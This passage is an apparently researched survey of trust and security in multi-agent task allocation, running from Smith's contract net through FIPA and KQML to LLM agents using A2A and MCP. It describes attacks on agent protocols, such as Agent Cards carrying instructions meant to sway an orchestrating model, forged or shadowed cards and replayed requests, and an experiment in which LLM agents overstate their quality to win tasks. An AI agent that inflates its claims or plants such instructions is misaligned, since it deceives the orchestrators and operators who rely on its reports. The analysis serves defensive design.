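# Security assumptions in multi-agent task allocation, from the contract net to LLM agent protocols

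## How task allocation protocols work and whom they trust

Task allocation is the problem of deciding which agent in a group does which job. An agent is a program that acts with some independence, such as the software on a sensor, a telephone company's pricing computer, or a large language model (LLM) that can call tools and send messages. When no central scheduler has information on what every agent can do and how busy it is, the agents decide among themselves, using a task allocation protocol that specifies which messages they send and in what order. Usually one agent, the manager, announces a task. Other agents reply with bids, which are offers to do the task along with claims about ability, price or both. The manager picks a bidder, which becomes the contractor and does the work.

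Any of these messages can be false. A bidder may lack the skill it advertises, and a contractor may report work it never did. The damage depends on what the protocol's designers assumed about the agents. The contract net protocol of 1980 is a good place to start because later work on task allocation, including current work on LLM agents, often starts there too.

### The signal task, message by message

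*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) addresses what Smith called the connection problem, in which a node (one computer in a network) with a task needs to find a suitable idle node, while idle nodes look for suitable tasks. His example is a simulated sensing network that maintains a map of vehicle traffic over a wide area. Some nodes have plenty of processing power but no sensors, while others have sensors but little processing power. When the network starts up, the powerful nodes must find sensor nodes to carry out the "signal task", which means gathering sensor data and extracting features from it.

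Node 25, one of the powerful nodes, opens by broadcasting a task announcement for a contract numbered 22-3-1. The announcement has four slots:

- The task abstraction is a brief description of the job. Here it gives the type of task (signal) and the manager's own position, 47° north and 17° east, so that a receiver can rank this task against others.
- The eligibility specification lists what a node must have in order to bid: a sensor, and a position inside area A.
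- The bid specification tells bidders what to put in a bid, in this case their position and the name and type of every sensor they carry.
- The expiration time is the deadline for bids, 17:30 on 28 February 1979.

Sensor nodes collect announcements from several managers and rank them by distance, since a nearby manager is easier to communicate with. Each sensor node bids to the nearest manager just before that manager's deadline. Node 42's bid gives its position and lists two sensors of type S (S1 and S2) and one of type T (T1). Manager node 25 evaluates the bids as a set, to get contractors spread well over its area with a suitable mix of sensors. Its award message to node 42 names only S1 and S2. Smith calls this mutual selection because each side chooses the other by its own criteria.

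Once the work begins, the contractor sends interim reports if the manager needs partial results, and a final report when it has finished. A contractor may also split its task, announce the pieces as subcontracts and act as manager for them. Bids are binding, but the manager can end a contract early with a termination message, which also ends any subcontracts. Roles are not fixed in advance, and most nodes are managers and contractors at the same time.

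Smith also provides two shortcuts. A manager that already knows which node it wants can skip the announcement and send a directed award, which the node accepts or refuses with a reason. When the network is so busy that announcements bring no bids, an idle node can broadcast a "node available" message that briefly describes its abilities, the kind of task it will take and a deadline. A manager with a matching task then replies with a directed award.

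### What Smith takes on trust

Smith does not discuss lying or attacks in the paper, so readers must infer his assumptions about trust from the design. He defines distributed problem solving as cooperative because no node has enough information to solve the whole problem, so the nodes must share what they know. He does not discuss the nodes' motives, presumably because one team programs every node.

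Node 42 decides for itself whether it meets the eligibility condition "must have sensor". Smith introduced the eligibility specification to reduce traffic by stopping nodes from sending useless bids, and it does that well as long as the nodes are honest. A dishonest node can ignore it. The manager sees the position and sensor list stated in the bid, and can notice if the position is outside area A, but the bid includes no evidence for either.

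The default settings of CNET, Smith's simulator, rely even more on nodes being honest. If the user supplies no rule for ranking bids, CNET prefers the bidder that asks for the least additional information before starting. This saves messages when nodes are honest, but a node that falsely claimed to have everything it needed would rank first. CNET also stores whatever the contractor reports as the result of the task by default.

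New nodes join by listening for announcements and bidding on them. They do not have to tell the other nodes that they exist. Smith presents this as an advantage over schemes in which someone must explicitly link each new node to the rest, and it is an advantage for a sensing network that grows as people add sensors. It also means that no node has a list of which nodes should be in the network.

The Distributed Computing System (DCS), an earlier network from which Smith took the basic idea of bidding, notarized contracts centrally. Smith deliberately left the notary out of the contract net, which saves messages and keeps the negotiation local but removes another possible safeguard. He does not mention that, as a result, only the manager and the contractor hold a record of what they agreed, so nobody else can settle the matter if their accounts differ.

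He does plan for breakdown. A manager can detect that its contractor has failed, then announce the contract again and award it to another node. Nodes keep recently finished contracts for a while to help recovery if a manager fails. No single node's failure can block negotiation altogether, and a late bid at worst leads to a poorer choice of contractors. A lower-level protocol handles reliable message delivery. Throughout, he assumes that a bad node stops responding. A node that answers promptly with invented data appears healthy, so the manager has no reason to announce the task again, and if it did, the same node could bid a second time.

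These assumptions were reasonable for a simulation but fit the application less well. Tracking vehicles over a wide area is of military interest (the US Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Canadian defence department both supported the research), and an opponent would have had good reason to plant a sensor node. Such a node could hear the announcement, claim to have two sensors in area A, receive the award and fill the map with vehicles that do not exist, all without sending a message that the protocol forbids.

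### The benevolent agent assumption

Five years later, in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) named the underlying premise the benevolent agent assumption. They wrote that virtually everyone in distributed artificial intelligence supposed that agents had identical, or at least non-conflicting, goals. Such agents share data when they have it and carry out tasks when another agent asks. Rosenschein and Genesereth rejected this assumption as a general model because real agents would meet others with different owners. Their examples included autonomous military vehicles from two allied armies, each with its own orders, vehicles from opposing armies that both gain by avoiding a fight for the moment, and an automated secretary arranging a meeting with someone else's.

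The paper replaces the assumption of benevolence with game theory. Each agent assigns a payoff to every combination of moves the agents might make, then names the joint outcomes it would accept, called its offer group. The outcomes in everyone's offer group make up the deal. If there are several, an arbiter chooses one, and the agents must then carry out their parts. The agents no longer have to wish each other well, but the paper assumes a fair arbiter and some means of compelling them to keep their word, which shifts much of the trust from the agents to the institution around them.

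The paper also touches on agents whose moves might be random or even malevolent. In one example, the first agent gets 1 or 0 from move A, depending on what the other agent does, and 3 or 2 from move B. The worst result of B is better than the best result of A, so B is the right move whatever the other agent wants. Such a guarantee is attractive because it requires no assumptions about the other agent's motives, but it is hard to get in task allocation, where the manager's payoff from awarding a task depends mostly on what the contractor does next. Some of the paper's other results do require assumptions about motives. For example, an agent can normally leave out of its offer group any deal that gives it no more than it could get without a deal, but this can fail against a perverse opponent who grants the agent its best outcome only if it has also offered a bad one.

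Once researchers stopped assuming that agents were benevolent, the field divided. Rosenschein and Zlotkin, in *Consenting Agents*, the text of a 1993 lecture, explain the division by who designs the agents. In distributed problem solving, a single body can set every agent's preferences at design time, so a researcher can build in any behaviour found to be good for the system. In what they call multi-agent systems, the agents come from different designers and nobody can set all their preferences, so the rules of interaction have to give selfish agents a reason to behave well. Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagine engineers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony agreeing on how the scheduling programs in their handheld computers will deal with each other. One of the engineers insists that the rules must leave no opening for manipulative agents.

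Their example of what rules can do is a telephone that collects prices from the carriers before each long-distance call and picks the cheapest. Suppose MCI can carry the call for 18 cents a minute, AT&T bids 20 and Sprint bids 23. If the winner is paid its own bid, MCI has a reason to guess at its rivals' prices and bid higher. If it bids 21, it loses a call that it could have carried most cheaply. If the winner is instead paid the second-lowest bid, MCI does best to bid its true minimum of 18, because its bid determines whether it wins but not how much it is paid. A set of rules that turns bids into an allocation and payments is called a mechanism, and it is truthful if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In a retrospective on research at the Hebrew University, Rosenschein traces the use of mechanism design in artificial intelligence to a 1989 paper and his group's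 work on coalitions to 1993.

### Crashed, self-interested and malicious agents

An agent can fail a manager in three ways that call for different defences. A crashed agent stops working. A self-interested agent lies or cheats when it gains from it, and otherwise follows the rules. A malicious agent wants to do harm, even at a loss to itself.

The contract net handled crashed agents by re-announcing their tasks. Auctions dealt with self-interested agents by setting payments so that agents gain nothing by lying. Coalition formation is the study of groups of agents that take on a task together and share what they earn. In the tradition Rosenschein describes, it also concerns self-interested agents, and a central question is how to divide the earnings so that no member would do better by leaving.

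None of the three traditions focused mainly on malicious agents, and the incentive-based ones have trouble handling them. Suppose a fourth carrier joins the telephone auction and wants calls to fail. It bids one cent, wins every call and drops the line. The second-price rule discourages bids below true cost only if the bidder cares about losing money. Truthfulness in the technical sense means that a bidder can't profit more by misstating its cost, so it gives the manager no assurance about a bidder that isn't seeking profit.

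A truthful mechanism does not help much with crashes either, since a carrier may bid honestly and then break down. Defences against severe failures do not always cover milder ones, so a designer has to decide which kinds of failure to expect and provide for each.

### Orchestrators, MCP and A2A

LLM agents have revived the problem. In a typical system, an LLM agent called the orchestrator takes the manager's role, splitting a job into parts and assigning them to other agents. If one developer writes all the agents, they can use any message format. Agents from different companies used to need custom code for each pairing, which two open standards now replace. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets agents find each other and delegate tasks. An agent often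 uses both, accepting a job over A2A and calling its tools over MCP to complete it.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) gives an example in which a planner agent needs a driving route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls. It delegates the job to a vendor's agent that it has never dealt with. In A2A, the planner is the client and the vendor's agent is the remote agent, corresponding to the manager and contractor in the contract net.

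The planner first fetches the vendor's Agent Card, a structured file in which an agent describes itself. By default the card is at a fixed address on the vendor's web domain, but a client can also get it from a registry or from its own configuration. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists the card's main fields: a name, a description and a provider; the network addresses where the agent accepts requests; how a client must authenticate; and a list of skills, each with a description, tags and example prompts.

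A2A leaves the next step, choosing an agent, almost entirely to the client. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes the name and description on an agent's card as short, ordinary-language text that an orchestrating LLM reads to understand what the agent is for. The skills listed on the card have no formal meaning either. According to Ghumare, the client therefore matches a task to an agent by calling a model or using a routing table that its developers write. A hostile provider can write its card to influence that model, and can even put instructions in the card. Card signatures and authentication are both optional.

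After choosing an agent, the planner sends its request in a message. The vendor's agent may reply at once with another message. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) explains that if the agent judges that the work will take some time, it instead creates a task and returns an identifier the client can use to refer to it later. The task has a fixed set of possible states. It starts as submitted and becomes working. It can pause as "input required" if the agent needs more information, or as "authorization required" if it needs a credential or someone's approval. It ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected, and then accepts no further messages. A ninth state, "unspecified", covers everything else. The client can ask for the current state at any time, hold a connection open for updates, or register an address where the agent will send them.

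The result, here the route, comes back as an artifact, which may be a document, an image or structured data. The planner can act on it or pass it along, and *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) notes that downstream agents may use or relay such outputs.

A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The client receives the agent's card, the task's identifier and states, and whatever the agent returns, but has no access to the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documentation defines "completed" as meaning that a task has finished successfully, but the remote agent sets that state itself. The client therefore relies on the agent's own report of success, much as the manager in Smith's contract net relied on the contractor's final report.

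Set side by side, the two protocols match at some steps and part company at others:

| Step | Contract net | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Making the task known | Announcement to many nodes | No counterpart; the client looks for an agent |
| Describing ability | Bid, written for this task | Agent Card, written in advance for any task |
| Giving out the task | Award to a bidder | Message to the chosen agent |
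| Declining | Refusal of a directed award, with a reason | Rejected state |
| Reporting progress | Interim report | Status and artifact updates |
| Delivering the result | Final report | Artifact, then completed state |
| Stopping early | Termination message | Cancel request |

A2A's exchange is closest to the shortcut that Smith designed for busy networks, in which an idle node advertises itself and a manager replies with a directed award. Unlike Smith's "node available" message, which expires and indicates that the node is idle now, an Agent Card is a standing advertisement, and none of the main fields that Rijo lists gives the agent's current load. More important for security, a client that goes straight from card to request sees no competing offers for the task that might make a false claim look suspicious.

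Some recent work on LLM agents returns to the missing steps. *COALESCE* (2025), a paper on outsourcing tasks among LLM agents, describes the contract net alongside A2A and its Agent Cards, and raises a difficulty that Smith did not face. A node in Smith's system either has a sensor of type S or doesn't, but an LLM's skills are often matters of quality, and the same agent may do a task well once and badly the next time. This makes it hard for a manager to compare bids and to decide whether a contractor has fulfilled its contract.

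*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a whole marketplace and illustrates it with a hypothetical currency trade. One agent offers to finish in eight minutes with 99.97% accuracy, a second in nine minutes with 99.95%, and each puts up 3,800 units of the market's currency as collateral. A mediator awards the task to the faster bidder, registers the other as a standby and signs a record of the agreement. The standby can take over if the first agent crashes, much as re-announcement let another agent take over in Smith's design. The collateral gives a self-interested agent something to lose, and the mediator's signature restores the notary role that Smith had dropped.

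### The present state of A2A

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, dates from 12 March 2026. In August 2026 the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that also hosts MCP, as A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced. Rijo reports that in November 2026 the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate.

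It is less clear how many people use A2A. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted more than 150 supporting organisations in April, and the cloud platforms of Google, Microsoft and Amazon all offer the protocol. Rijo, however, finds only 5 of 22 AI firms using it, and the developer Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, writes that usage remains low although many frameworks support it. A catalogue of public cards, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, lists 421 providers, of which 258 publish a card that conforms to version 1.0.0. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes a deployment in which Huawei's phone assistant hands tasks to agents inside other companies' apps, and names Tencent's WeChat as one of the first major apps to connect this way.

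The companies behind A2A include direct competitors, so the committee Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagined now more or less exists. It has agreed on formats, addresses and task states, but has not taken up the worried engineer's question. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, observe that A2A and MCP specify transport and discovery, but that neither guarantees efficient outcomes or resistance to strategic manipulation.

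How safe it is to assume that agents are benevolent depends on who owns them. Dougherty remarks that even the most advanced multi-agent workflows still run on a single machine. One developer usually controls every agent in such a workflow, so it is reasonable to assume good motives, though this does not rule out mistakes or hostile text from outside. When Huawei's assistant gives a task to WeChat, the agents belong to two companies with separate interests, and the assumption needs to be justified. A2A uses the same agent cards and task states in both cases.

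## Finding agents and knowing who they are

A manager that deals with other people's agents has to find them first and then know whose they are. Smith's contract net needed no directory, because a broadcast announcement reached every listening node. Nobody can broadcast to the whole internet, so later designers added directories where agents could look each other up.

### The FIPA directories

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, wrote the dominant standards of its time for communication between agents from different developers. A FIPA platform has two directories, both of which are agents. The agent management system (AMS) lists agents by name, like the white pages of a telephone book, and the directory facilitator (DF) lists services, like the yellow pages.

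A new agent first registers with the AMS, agreeing to report important changes, such as shutting down, and to let the AMS manage it. The AMS can order the agent to terminate and, if it refuses, delete its entry, which makes it practically invisible to other agents. An agent with a service to offer then registers a description with the DF. An agent that needs the service queries the DF, receives the provider's details and sends its request through the platform's message channel.

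Around 2000, Poslad and Calisti, in *Towards improved trust and security in FIPA agent platforms*, examined what each party to this arrangement takes on trust. The AMS keeps the record of agents' identities, but the standard did not require agents to authenticate (prove their identity). Smith's design coped well with crashed agents, but in FIPA's, a malicious agent could pose as a crashed agent until the real one recovered, and managers would keep sending tasks to the familiar name.

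The DF allowed only the agent that registered a description to change it, but without authentication an impostor could pass for that agent. The DF also accepted descriptions of any length and in any number, so a malicious provider could fill its storage or slow its searches with very long ones. The standard had no rule for treating providers of the same service fairly, so a DF might always favour the one that registered first.

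FIPA defined the meaning of messages by what the sender believes, wants and intends. For example, an agent that informs another of a fact should believe it. Poslad and Calisti note that this holds only if agents are truthful, and that FIPA cannot and should not stop them being "economical with the truth". They wanted the standard to provide encryption, signatures and integrity checks. A signature doesn't prevent an agent from lying, but it gives the recipient evidence of who sent the message.

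### The case for leaving security to someone else

FIPA had tried to provide security in its *Agent Security Management Specification* (1998), which added a security manager to the platform and under which the AMS would authenticate agents with pairs of cryptographic keys. The agent keeps one key private and publishes the other, which anyone can use to check signatures made with the private key. A sender could ask for protection by setting a field in the message's envelope, for example "confidentiality high", and the transport software would encrypt the message.

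Poslad and Calisti knew of no FIPA-based system that had reported using this model. By the time they wrote, FIPA had declared it obsolete, and the new agent management specification did not mention security. FIPA's catalogue lists the document's successor as "None".

They collected the reasons people gave for this gap: that security is complicated and belongs with specialists, that the software around the agents can supply it, that agents don't need to discuss it in their own language, that no single design suits every application, and that most agent systems were cooperative and ran inside one company's network.

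That last reason described the systems of the day fairly, but it no longer holds once agents meet strangers on an open network, which a common standard is meant to allow. The appeal to specialists is right about cryptography, and Poslad and Calisti themselves wanted to borrow from network security. But using an encryption library doesn't settle whether the DF should check who is changing an entry, so whoever writes the directory's rules has to decide that. The argument from the variety of applications has a similar flaw. Applications differ in how much secrecy they need, but any directory open to strangers needs a way to identify who is writing to it.

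The argument that the surrounding software provides enough security is harder to answer. A secure channel such as SSL, or its successor TLS, encrypts a connection and lets one end check the identity of the machine at the other. It does not by itself distinguish two agents on the same machine, and it protects data only while the data travels over that connection. FIPA messages passed through a shared channel, and directory entries sat in storage between being written and being read. Whether the lower layer is enough therefore depends on how many intermediaries handle a message or an entry.

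Poslad and Calisti settled on a modest minimum. Directories should authenticate the agents that write to them, agents should authenticate the directories, and two agents should be able to communicate privately when they need to.

### KQML and its list of threats

An older agent language, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), already had a security design. Thirunavukkarasu, Finin and Mayfield, in *Secret Agents*, proposed it in 1995, and Finin, Mayfield and Thirunavukkarasu, in *A Security Architecture for Agent Communication Language*, describe it in detail. Besides eavesdropping and corrupted messages, they wanted to stop the following attacks, which all have obvious uses in task allocation:

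- Masquerade: a rogue agent poses as another, perhaps by lifting the proof of identity out of a genuine message and attaching it to its own. It could bid under a trusted contractor's name.
- Replay: a rogue agent records a genuine message and sends it again later. A second copy of an award could make a contractor do the job twice.
- Repudiation: an agent denies having sent or received a message, such as a binding bid.

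In the basic version of the design, the sender computes a digest (a short fingerprint of the message), encrypts it with its own key and attaches it to the message. The receiver recomputes the digest and compares the two. If the message was changed, they won't match, and if the sender used a private key, nobody else could have produced the attachment. But a replayed message passes this test because it is genuine. The enhanced version adds one-time message numbers. Each message carries the number the receiver expects and an encrypted number for the next message, so a replayed message has a number that was already used.

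Finin and colleagues wanted the design to suit different styles of interaction, including the contract net. But the enhanced version works only when the sender knows who the recipient will be, so open task announcements, whose recipients aren't known in advance, get only the basic protection. Bidders can check who wrote an announcement but not whether it is fresh, so an attacker could replay an old one to draw bids for work that no longer exists. Smith's expiration time would limit the damage if all the nodes had accurate clocks, but Finin and colleagues refused to depend on synchronised time.

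They also argued that lower layers cannot provide all the security agents need. An agent should be able to reason about security, for example to choose whom it deals with, or to demand proof of identity only when something important depends on it. The argument is good but unfinished, and the text still has a placeholder for several missing paragraphs of it.

### Certificates for agents

*Securing Multi Agent Societies*, by Singh and Sycara, came closest to solving the problem that crashes had caused in FIPA. In its design, an agent asks an identity service for a name. If the name is free, the service issues a certificate, a signed document that binds the name to the agent's public key. The agent then registers its certificate and network address with a name server.

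After looking up an agent, a manager connects to its address, asks for the certificate and sends a random string *s*. The agent applies its private key *D* and returns *D*(*s*). The manager applies the public key *E* from the certificate and checks that *E*(*D*(*s*)) = *s*. If another agent has replaced the original at that address, it fails the test because it does not have *D*. Removing an entry from the name server requires the same proof.

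As Singh and Sycara define the scheme, an agent's request to the identity service contains its private key as well as its public one, so the service could pose as any agent it has certified. Poslad and Calisti had already criticised FIPA's 1998 model for keeping keys in two places like this. The scheme also uses the same key to sign documents and to answer challenges. An agent signs a document *d* by computing *D*(hash(*d*)), and it answers any challenge *s* by computing *D*(*s*). A hostile agent can therefore send hash(*d*) as its supposedly random challenge and receive a valid signature on *d*, which might be a bid. Using separate keys for the two purposes would prevent this.

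Singh and Sycara also argue that no agent would register a false address, since nobody could then reach it. This holds for a self-interested agent, but a malicious one might advertise a popular service at a victim's address so that many agents contact the victim.

They say that a certificate does not guarantee that an agent will tell the truth or provide the services it advertises. The scheme also lets one agent hold several identities, which matters for collusion.

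### Discovery in A2A

An A2A client can find Agent Cards at a fixed address on a provider's domain or by searching a registry. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* does not specify how agents register or how clients query the registry. Ghumare wrote in September 2026 that A2A still had no standard registry, so each operator decides who may write to its catalogue and what proof they must give. Among existing registries, the MCP Registry is a central catalogue, while the directory of AGNTCY, an open-source project for agent infrastructure, identifies each record by a hash of its contents. Changing a record therefore changes its identifier, but the hash does not show who wrote the record.

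Few agents seem to publish an Agent Card at the fixed address. *We Have All the Cards* reports a probe of 36.1 million domains that found 310 public cards, or about one per 116,000 domains. Some agents may keep their cards private or list them only in registries.

On security, A2A adopts the position that Poslad and Calisti had questioned. A2A Project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* treats a remote agent as an ordinary web application of the kind companies already run, and relies on the protections those applications use. A2A Project's early specification likewise has clients obtain their credentials, such as keys and access tokens, outside the protocol. The rules in version 1.0 are as follows:

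| | Required | Recommended or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Encryption in production | Client checks the server's certificate (recommended) |
| Requests to an agent | Server authenticates them by the methods on its card | Listing any method (optional) |
| Public Agent Card | Server makes one available | Provider signs it (optional); client checks the signature (recommended) |
| Extended card with more detail | Client authenticates first | Offering one (optional) |

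A2A's method of finding agents is more secure than FIPA's because it ties an agent's card to a domain name. If the client fetches the card over an encrypted connection and checks the server's certificate, it knows that the card comes from whoever controls the vendor's domain. A stranger's agent cannot answer in place of the vendor's agent if that agent crashes. A2A gets this protection from existing web security, without agent-specific mechanisms, which is the best evidence for leaving security to another layer.

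That protection doesn't cover a card that arrives by another route. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an agent framework, explains that TLS authenticates a connection, whereas a signature stays with the card when someone caches it, stores it or passes it through a registry. Without a signature, anyone who can substitute a card can send the client to another host, remove a requirement to authenticate or add abilities that the real agent lacks.

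### What a signature on a card proves

To sign a card, the provider first converts it to a standard form, with fixed rules for order and spacing, so that the same card always produces the same bytes. It then signs those bytes. The signature block identifies the key and may include a web address for fetching it. A client converts the card in the same way and uses the public key to check the signature against the resulting bytes.

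If the check succeeds, the holder of that key signed the card and nobody has changed it since. The client still has to know whose key it is. An impostor can forge a card, sign it with its own key and give the address where that key is available. If the client fetches the key from that address, the signature will pass the check. So the client needs its own list of trusted keys, or a rule that ties each key to a known organisation. Ghumare also treats these as separate steps, first verifying the signature and then deciding whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

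Because signing is optional, an attacker may not need a key. It can remove a card's signature and present the card as one of the many that were never signed. Vlcek and Zach faced a similar problem when they added encryption and authentication to FIPA agents. They kept secured agents compatible with ordinary ones but allowed a secured agent to refuse any agent that had not authenticated. An A2A client can adopt the same policy, but it would lose access to every provider that doesn't sign its card.

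Even a correctly signed card from a known company may contain false claims about the agent's abilities, as *We Have All the Cards* stresses. An attacker who has broken into the company's domain may also have replaced the card. This is worse than a newly registered malicious domain, because the client may have vetted the company and put it on an approved list. A signature helps only if the attacker did not also get the signing key.

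### Impersonation and forged listings

*Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) applies the MAESTRO threat-modelling method to A2A, and its list of threats is much like the one for KQML thirty years earlier. Both lists include masquerade, which in A2A can involve a forged card on a lookalike domain or a fake server to which the attacker diverts traffic. Both also include replay, in which the attacker resends a captured task request so that the server does the work more than once. A third A2A threat, an insider who alters task states or switches off logging to hide what happened, resembles repudiation in the KQML list.

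Standard web protections stop some of these attacks but not others. Checking the server's certificate defeats a diversion to a fake server, because the impostor has no valid certificate for the vendor's domain. The check doesn't help against a lookalike domain, whose owner can get a valid certificate for the misspelt name. TLS stops an eavesdropper from replaying a request, but someone who obtains the request unencrypted, for instance from a gateway or a log, can still replay it if they also obtain a credential that still works.

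Registries introduce further vulnerabilities. In an example from *Agentic AI Security* (2025), an agent searches for another that can summarise email, and an adversary forges the reply so that a malicious agent gets the job and presumably access to the email. Ghumare describes shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address where clients send requests. Checking for a signature from a key the client already trusts would expose the change, because the provider signs the address too.

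It is unclear how often such attacks would succeed. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) cites success rates of up to 70% for spoofing in peer-to-peer discovery. That figure is a poor guide to A2A when agents fetch cards from known domains, but it may be a better guide to systems where agents accept listings from one another. The paper also criticises A2A for having no central verification, and finds a similar weakness in the Agent Communication Protocol (since merged into A2A) when registry entries are unsigned.

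### New proposals for identity

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) starts from the observation that an agent's identity does not determine what it may do. An agent with a broad, long-lasting credential can authenticate correctly and still have access to far more than its current task requires. AGNTCY wants an agent to prove cryptographically who created it and what it may do for a particular task, in a way that other organisations can check without sharing a central issuer. Singh and Sycara's certificates established only identity, and two agents certified in unrelated domains had no common authority, so one of them had to get a second identity or trust the other's issuer blindly.

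*Decentralized Multi-Agent System with Trust-Aware Communication* (Ding, Twabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the registry on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can rewrite. Each agent has an identifier that leads to a description of its abilities. Ding and colleagues write that the cryptographic link between the two prevents "impersonation or misrepresentation". The link does help against impersonation, but it shows only that the description is the agent's own, so an agent can still publish a false description of itself.

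Their treatment of repudiation is stronger. Before sending a request, the user's agent records a hash of it on the blockchain, along with the identifiers of both agents. The provider later records a hash of its encrypted response. Neither side can then plausibly deny its part. This reduces privacy, because anyone who can read the record learns which agent contacted which, and when. An observer may also be able to guess the text of a short, predictable request and confirm the guess by hashing it, unless the sender added random data before hashing.

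### What an announcement gives away

Before a manager and a contractor can find each other, one of them has to make itself known publicly, and in the contract net the manager does this. Node 25's announcement disclosed its position, the area it wanted to watch, the sensors it needed from others and its deadline. Every listening node received all this without having to do anything in return. If a carmaker's agent openly announced a job translating a safety recall into nine languages by Friday, rival firms would learn of the recall whether or not they bid.

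Encryption helps little, because the manager wants strangers to read the announcement. The manager can instead keep the announcement vague and send the details only to the winner, and Smith's short task abstraction partly has this effect. But bidders then know less about the job and bid less accurately.

Directories shift exposure from managers to providers. FIPA's DF gave providers' details to anyone who asked, while agents looking for a service generally kept their preferences from the DF and told only the providers they approached. In A2A, a client can similarly read many cards without announcing its task, although a registry's operator sees what it searches for. The client then sends the task to the agent it chooses, and if that agent is an impostor, the attacker gets the client's data. Providers have gained some protection since FIPA. The A2A Project suggests that registries show the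 public a limited card and authenticated partners a fuller one. In *SD Agent*, a draft internet standard, Nandakumar proposes selective disclosure for agents, which means revealing some signed facts about oneself while withholding others. LLM marketplaces that bring back open bidding will expose managers again.

### Which defences A2A has kept

A2A has the main defences against impersonation, but they came from the web and several are optional. The A2A Project's page on discovery cites a web standard for fixed addresses and mentions neither FIPA nor KQML, although a curated registry does nearly the same job as FIPA's directory facilitator. A2A doesn't require directories to authenticate whoever writes to them, which is the first item of Poslad and Calisti's minimum, and leaves that decision to each registry. A provider can sign its card, but A2A has no equivalent of KQML's signatures on individual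 messages, so if a contractor denies having accepted a job, the client has little to show a third party except its own logs.

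## Claims of ability in bids

A manager that knows whose agent it has still has to judge whether the agent can do the job. In the contract net and in A2A, the main evidence is what the agent states about itself, in a bid or on a card. Many claims about LLM agents, such as a quality score or a level of confidence, are matters of degree and easy to inflate.

A manager that picks the bidder with the highest claimed score rewards exaggeration, because a dishonest agent can claim any score, while an honest one is limited by its ability. A single agent that claims 0.99 beats any number of honest agents below that level. Weak agents have the most to gain from exaggerating, because strong ones would win some work anyway. Even when no agent lies, the highest score tends to come from one that has overestimated its ability.

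### Prakash's experiment

Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, tested whether such a manager can do worse than one that chooses at random. The main experiment simulated ten agents with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality to within 0.02. The other three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which made their claims the highest in the pool. The quality of each finished task was the agent's true quality plus a little random noise. Prakash assigned 100 tasks at random, 100 by claimed quality and 100 by attested quality. An attestation is a statement about an agent signed by someone else.

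A smaller test used real models from Anthropic: Claude Sonnet, the weaker Claude Haiku, and a copy of Haiku instructed to answer in one or two sentences. The restricted copy claimed a quality of 0.95, while the other two claimed 0.85 and 0.80. Sonnet also scored the answers to ten reasoning tasks on a scale of 1 to 10.

| How the manager chose | Simulation: mean quality | Simulation: tasks won by inflating agents | Claude test: mean mark |
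|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 25% | 9.30 |
| By claimed quality | 0.55 | 100% | 8.90 |
| By attested quality | 0.95 | 0% | 9.30 |

In both tests, choosing by claims did worse than choosing at random. A manager that ranks agents by their claims picks whichever agent claims the most, so it does worse than chance whenever that agent's true quality is below average. In the simulation, the agents that won work by exaggerating had a true quality of about 0.55. The manager would have done well if an agent with a true quality of 0.9 had exaggerated instead.

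The effect therefore depends on how many agents lie and by how much. Prakash tried 36 combinations of pool size, share of dishonest agents and amount of inflation. Ranking by claims was worse than random choice in 10 of them, mostly where at least 30% of the agents were dishonest and their inflation was medium or high. When few agents lied or the inflation was small, ranking by claims could still be better than random choice.

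The figure of 0.95 for attested quality is less informative than it looks because "attested" meant the true value in the simulation, so the manager picked the best agent every time. A real attestation would come from an evaluator who might be careless or out of date. In the Claude test, the manager with attested scores always chose Sonnet and got the same average mark as random choice, 9.30 out of 10. That mark leaves little room for improvement, and ten tasks are too few to detect a small one. But Sonnet was judging its own answers in that condition, which if anything should have raised its marks.

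Prakash's earlier paper, *LDP* (2026), also found clearer evidence that bad scores do harm than that good scores help. When several agents' answers were combined, accurate data on their confidence did not significantly improve the result (p = 0.47), while noisy data made it worse.

Prakash's remedy is to label each quality score with its origin. The agent may have claimed the score, the manager's software may have observed it in recent work, a trusted third party may have attested to it, or an outside service may have measured it on a benchmark. A manager can then ignore self-claimed scores. Each label applies to one skill, since an agent may have a benchmark result for programming but only its own claim for creative writing. The labels also need dates, because a provider can change the model behind an agent after someone has tested it. Prakash has not built the system of issuers, signatures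 and expiry dates that would make the labels trustworthy. A signed card doesn't make them trustworthy either, since the provider signs its own claims.

The paper cites KQML, FIPA's agent language, and older work on software contracts, trust management and reputation systems. It cites neither the contract net nor any work on mechanism design, although Prakash calls inflated claims "a mechanism design failure" and that field had an answer to the problem more than twenty years earlier.

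### Paying for results

In *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, written around 2002 and put online later, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013) consider what they call fault-tolerant mechanism design, in which agents differ in cost and reliability. Each agent knows what it would cost to attempt a task and how likely it is to succeed, but the manager knows neither and has to ask the agents.

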